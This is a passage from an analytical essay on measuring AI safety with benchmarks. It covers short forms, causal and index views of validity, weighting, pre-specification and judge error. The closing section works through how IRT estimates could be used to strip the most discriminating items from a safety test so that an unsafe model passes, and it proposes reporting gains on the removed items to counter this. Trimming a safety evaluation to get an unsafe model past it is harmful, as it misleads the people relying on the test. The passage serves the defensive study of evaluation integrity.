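Psychologists also have a long history of shortening questionnaires badly. In *On the sins of short-form development*, Smith, McCarthy and Anderson (2000) criticize researchers for being too optimistic that the validity of a full questionnaire carries over to a short version. They accept short forms, which earlier reviewers had opposed altogether, but want developers to meet high standards of validity.

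A simple calculation shows how little can be inherited. Suppose a full safety benchmark correlates at 0.4 with some measure of harm avoided in deployment, and a short version correlates at 0.9 with the full benchmark. If p and q are these two correlations, the short version's correlation with the deployment measure must lie between

pq − √((1 − p²)(1 − q²)) and pq + √((1 − p²)(1 − q²))

Here the correlation between the short version and the criterion could be anywhere from −0.04 to +0.76. The short version could predict behaviour in deployment much better than the full benchmark, or be useless, even though it meets the threshold that Spagliardi and colleagues used for their short safety tests. Values near the middle are more plausible for a random subset, but a selection rule that favours one behaviour could move the correlation towards either limit. Researchers need to compare the short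 version with the criterion directly, and for most safety benchmarks nobody has done this even for the full version.

### An attribute that causes the answers

Statistics can't determine which items to use, so the choice depends partly on what kind of thing a safety score is. *The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) gives the strictest account of validity. A test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the test results. The strength of this definition is that it rules out mere correlation. For example, a model's release date may predict how often it refuses, but refusal rate isn't a valid measure of release date because the date doesn't cause the refusals.

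Stanford AIMS Lab applies the definition by tracing the ways training can change a score. A model that has memorized items or learned a new answer format can score higher without any change in the attribute. A gain is evidence of safer behaviour only if the training changed the attribute and that change affected the answers.

If one attribute causes all the answers, choosing items is largely a technical problem, because dropping an item makes the score less precise but doesn't change what it measures. But "safety" may not name such an attribute. Yu and colleagues argue in *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* that safety depends on users and circumstances as well as on the model. GPT-5 is more capable than GPT-2, but someone could reasonably judge it less safe, because it may be able to help design a weapon and GPT-2 can't.

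A defender of the causal account can apply it to narrower attributes instead. Stewart and colleagues do this with the tendency to refuse harmful requests, a promising candidate because developers deliberately train it. But Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden argue in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* that a cause inferred from differences between people can't be assumed to work within one person. To draw conclusions about individuals, researchers have to include the processes within each person in the measurement model. The same caution seems right when comparing one AI model before and after training.

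### A separate argument for each use

Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, argues that a test is valid or invalid only for a particular use of its results. The evaluator starts from that use, sets out every step from the answers to the intended conclusion, states what each step assumes, and checks whether the assumptions are plausible.

The claim that a model now refuses more requests like the 60 harmful ones in the invented suite requires a trustworthy judge and a fair sample of such requests. The claim that the model is now suitable for a hospital also requires evidence that it still answers the staff's questions, which those 60 items can't provide. The gain of 23.3 supports the claim about refusals but is nearly irrelevant to the claim about hospital use.

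This approach suits a disputed construct because people can agree on which claims a score supports without agreeing on what safety is. But the check is less demanding when the claim is modest, so a developer can defend a modest statement about refusals in the technical report and still put "safer" in the headline.

Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, objects that the word "validity" covers two incompatible concerns, what a score means and whether people should use it for a particular purpose. In AI, a benchmark could measure refusal very accurately and still be a bad basis for deciding which model to release. Evidence that answers one question doesn't answer the other, so an evaluator should address both.

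### Safety as an index

A cost-of-living index adds up the prices of rent, bread, fuel and other goods, weighted by how much people buy of each. Nobody expects the prices to share one cause, and nobody would remove bread because its price rarely moves with rent. One can treat safety in the same way, as a weighted sum of separate behaviours:

safety gain = w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + … + wₖgₖ

Each g is the gain on one behaviour, and each w is its weight. On this view, dropping an item changes the definition of safety, at least slightly, and a low correlation with the other items is no reason to drop it.

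Under the index view, a low alpha is harmless. Under the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, a set of professional guidelines, developers who report one total should show that the items behave coherently, as Jiang and colleagues explain. A developer who reports an index can't meet that requirement and shouldn't have to, but should justify the weights to readers.

Data can supply part of that reason. Yu and colleagues recommend combining the likelihood of a failure with its severity, as safety engineers do. They calculate that two systems with similar benchmark scores can differ about tenfold in implied deployment risk after accounting for how common each kind of request is.

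Suppose model A gives harmful answers to 2% of a common kind of request and 10% of a rare kind, while model B gives them to 10% of the common kind and 2% of the rare kind. Averaged over the two kinds, both models have a 6% failure rate. If a million conversations contain 1,000 common requests and 10 rare ones, A fails about 21 times and B about 100 times. But on the rare requests alone, A fails about once and B about 0.2 times. If a rare failure does more than 100 times as much harm as a common one, A is the more dangerous model.

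A company could look up the frequencies in this example, but the severity ratio is partly a value judgement, and benchmark makers rarely defend one. Of the 210 safety benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, 36 distinguished levels of severity and only 14 gave a principled justification for the levels. Yu and colleagues also try converting failures into money, and estimate that a medium-sized platform's liability would be on the order of $10,000 a year under typical assumptions. This puts different harms on one scale, but it counts a harm only to the extent that someone would have to pay for it.

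An index can't be wrong in the way a thermometer can, because its maker chooses what it contains. A gain on the listed behaviours also gives no reason to expect a gain on any others. An evaluator who uses a model's responses to old jailbreaks to predict its response to a new one has to assume that something in the model affects both. The index view therefore works best for combining behaviours, and the causal account works best for measuring each one.

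Stewart and colleagues draw nearly the same division. They accept that a composite score can rank models on overall safety, but they cite Salaudeen and colleagues (2025) in adding that it can't show which model is safer on any particular behaviour. Jiang and colleagues make a similar point about capability, citing the warning in Bean and colleagues' *Measuring what Matters* that total scores alone can mislead.

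The accounts also differ over unnecessary refusals. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application* treats them as a contaminant in tests of resistance to attack. On the index view, they can count against a model in their own right. Both views give a reason to include harmless requests, but only the index view requires deciding how much weight to give them.

### Fixing the test in advance

A developer can fix the items, weights and scoring rules before training. Otherwise, the developer can easily calculate the gain on several sets of items and report the largest. If training has no effect and the measured gains on ten sets have independent errors with a standard deviation of 3 points, the largest measured gain will average about 4.6 points.

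Stanford AIMS Lab recommends a written specification for red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The specification lists the kinds of attack, the minimum number of items for each, the range of difficulty and the scoring rules. The minimums keep small groups of items that a selection based on agreement would remove. The scoring rules also affect the measured failure rate. If a model gives a harmful answer on 1% of attempts, it fails an item 1% of the time when it gets one attempt, but 98% of the time when it gets 392 attempts and any harmful answer counts as a failure.

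A test fixed before training can still be narrow, and a developer who knows what the training will target can choose favourable items. Stanford AIMS Lab warns that item response theory (IRT) parameters estimated before further training may no longer apply afterwards, so a plan that fixes the parameters should also require checking that they still fit after training.

The judge's error rate can change even if everything else is fixed. Suppose 10% of a model's answers are harmful both before and after training, and the judge catches 90% of them. If the judge wrongly flags 5% of harmless answers before training and 15% afterwards, perhaps because the model's style has changed, the measured rate of harmful answers rises from 13.5% to 22.5%. People need to check a sample of answers from both versions to detect this.

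### Showing how much the items matter

Reporting each behaviour separately avoids having to choose weights. With the invented suite, readers would see all four gains and could look at the ones that matter to them. Smits and colleagues reach a similar solution for questionnaires, using a battery of separate tests that are each reliable but correlate weakly with one another. They warn that this takes a lot of resources. If 400 items cover eight behaviours equally, the standard error for each behaviour is about 2.8 times as large as for the whole suite. If each behaviour has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm across all eight is 34%. The developer still has to choose the items within each behaviour.

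Readers who need one number can ask for its range under every set of weights that someone could reasonably defend. If the invented suite omits truthfulness and keeps the same mix of harmful requests, the gain is 23.3 − 43.3w, where w is the weight on harmless requests. If reasonable people put w between 10% and 50%, the gain lies between +19.0 and +1.7, so they can agree that the training helped but not on how much. Someone who thinks w should be 60% would see a loss, so people still have to agree on which weights are reasonable. A developer can also make a result look robust by including many similar sets of weights.

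A leave-one-group-out check recalculates the gain after removing each group of items in turn.

| Group removed from the invented suite | Gain on the rest |
|---|---|
| None | +10.0 |
| Direct harmful requests | −3.3 |
| Contextual harmful requests | +10.0 |
| Harmless requests | +17.5 |
| Truthfulness questions | +12.5 |

Readers should know that the overall gain depends on the direct requests. Those requests may be the ones that matter most, so the dependence doesn't make them bad items. The check can also miss a dependence if two groups are near-copies, since removing one leaves the other in place. It can't reveal anything about behaviours the suite never tested, and according to Yu and colleagues, 81% of the safety benchmarks they reviewed cover only known, predefined risks.

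### Evidence from outside the developer's test

Held-out items, which the developer hasn't seen during training, help detect a model that has learned particular questions. They do little to correct a narrow definition of safety if the same people wrote them to the same plan as the original items. They also become less useful if the developer keeps using them to choose between models.

Publishing the result for every item, before and after training, lets other people weight the items as they choose. Jiang and colleagues have started OpenEval, a public repository of such data. Publishing the items themselves also lets readers challenge the answer key. Stanford AIMS Lab describes a prompt in one "harmful" set that asks for tips on using adult dating apps, which a reader could easily recognize as harmless. But published items can end up in training data, so a developer might release results for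 all the items and the text of only some. Neither kind of publication shows how the model would respond to items that were not in the test.

Incidents in deployment are the closest thing to a criterion. If incidents don't fall after a benchmark gain, that is a reason to question the items or their weights. But serious incidents are rare. If a failure occurs once in 100,000 conversations and training halves the rate, detecting the fall at two standard errors takes about 2.4 million conversations with each version, enough to expect 24 incidents before training and 12 after. The users, the company's filters and incident reporting would also have to stay roughly the same. Incident counts also leave out people who needed help and didn't get it, unless someone records needless refusals as incidents.

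### Deliberate misuse

Ai2 warns that someone could deliberately weaken a safety evaluation by using BenchMIRT estimates to find and remove the most informative questions, so that an unsafe model could pass.

Suppose a test has 50 items that separate models well (discrimination 2, difficulty 1) and 50 that separate them poorly (discrimination 0.5, difficulty −3). An unsafe model with an ability of 0 scores 47% on the whole test, and a safer one with an ability of 2 scores 90%. If someone removes the first 50 items, the unsafe model scores 82% and the safer one 92%. With a pass mark of 80%, the unsafe model fails the full test but passes the shortened one. The model's developer could describe the removal as a way to make the test cheaper to run.

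Ai2 published its work anyway, arguing that existing tools already let people trim evaluations this way and that knowing what benchmark questions measure is worth the risk. The first reason is strong, because a developer can drop the items its own model fails without IRT, and anyone with a response matrix can estimate the item parameters. Published estimates make trimming easier, especially when predicting which items a new model will fail, but keeping them secret would offer little protection and would make it harder for outsiders to notice that someone had removed the most discriminating items.

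Intent is hard to prove, because a well-meaning analyst who removes "misfitting" items can produce the same weak test. Reporting the gain on the removed items as well as the kept ones works in either case. If f is the share of items kept,

full gain = f × gain on kept items + (1 − f) × gain on removed items

For the harmful requests in the invented suite, that is 0.6 × 23.3 + 0.4 × (−10) = +10. The developer has to run the removed items at least once before training and once after, so the short test saves less, but readers can see the 10-point loss that the selection left out.
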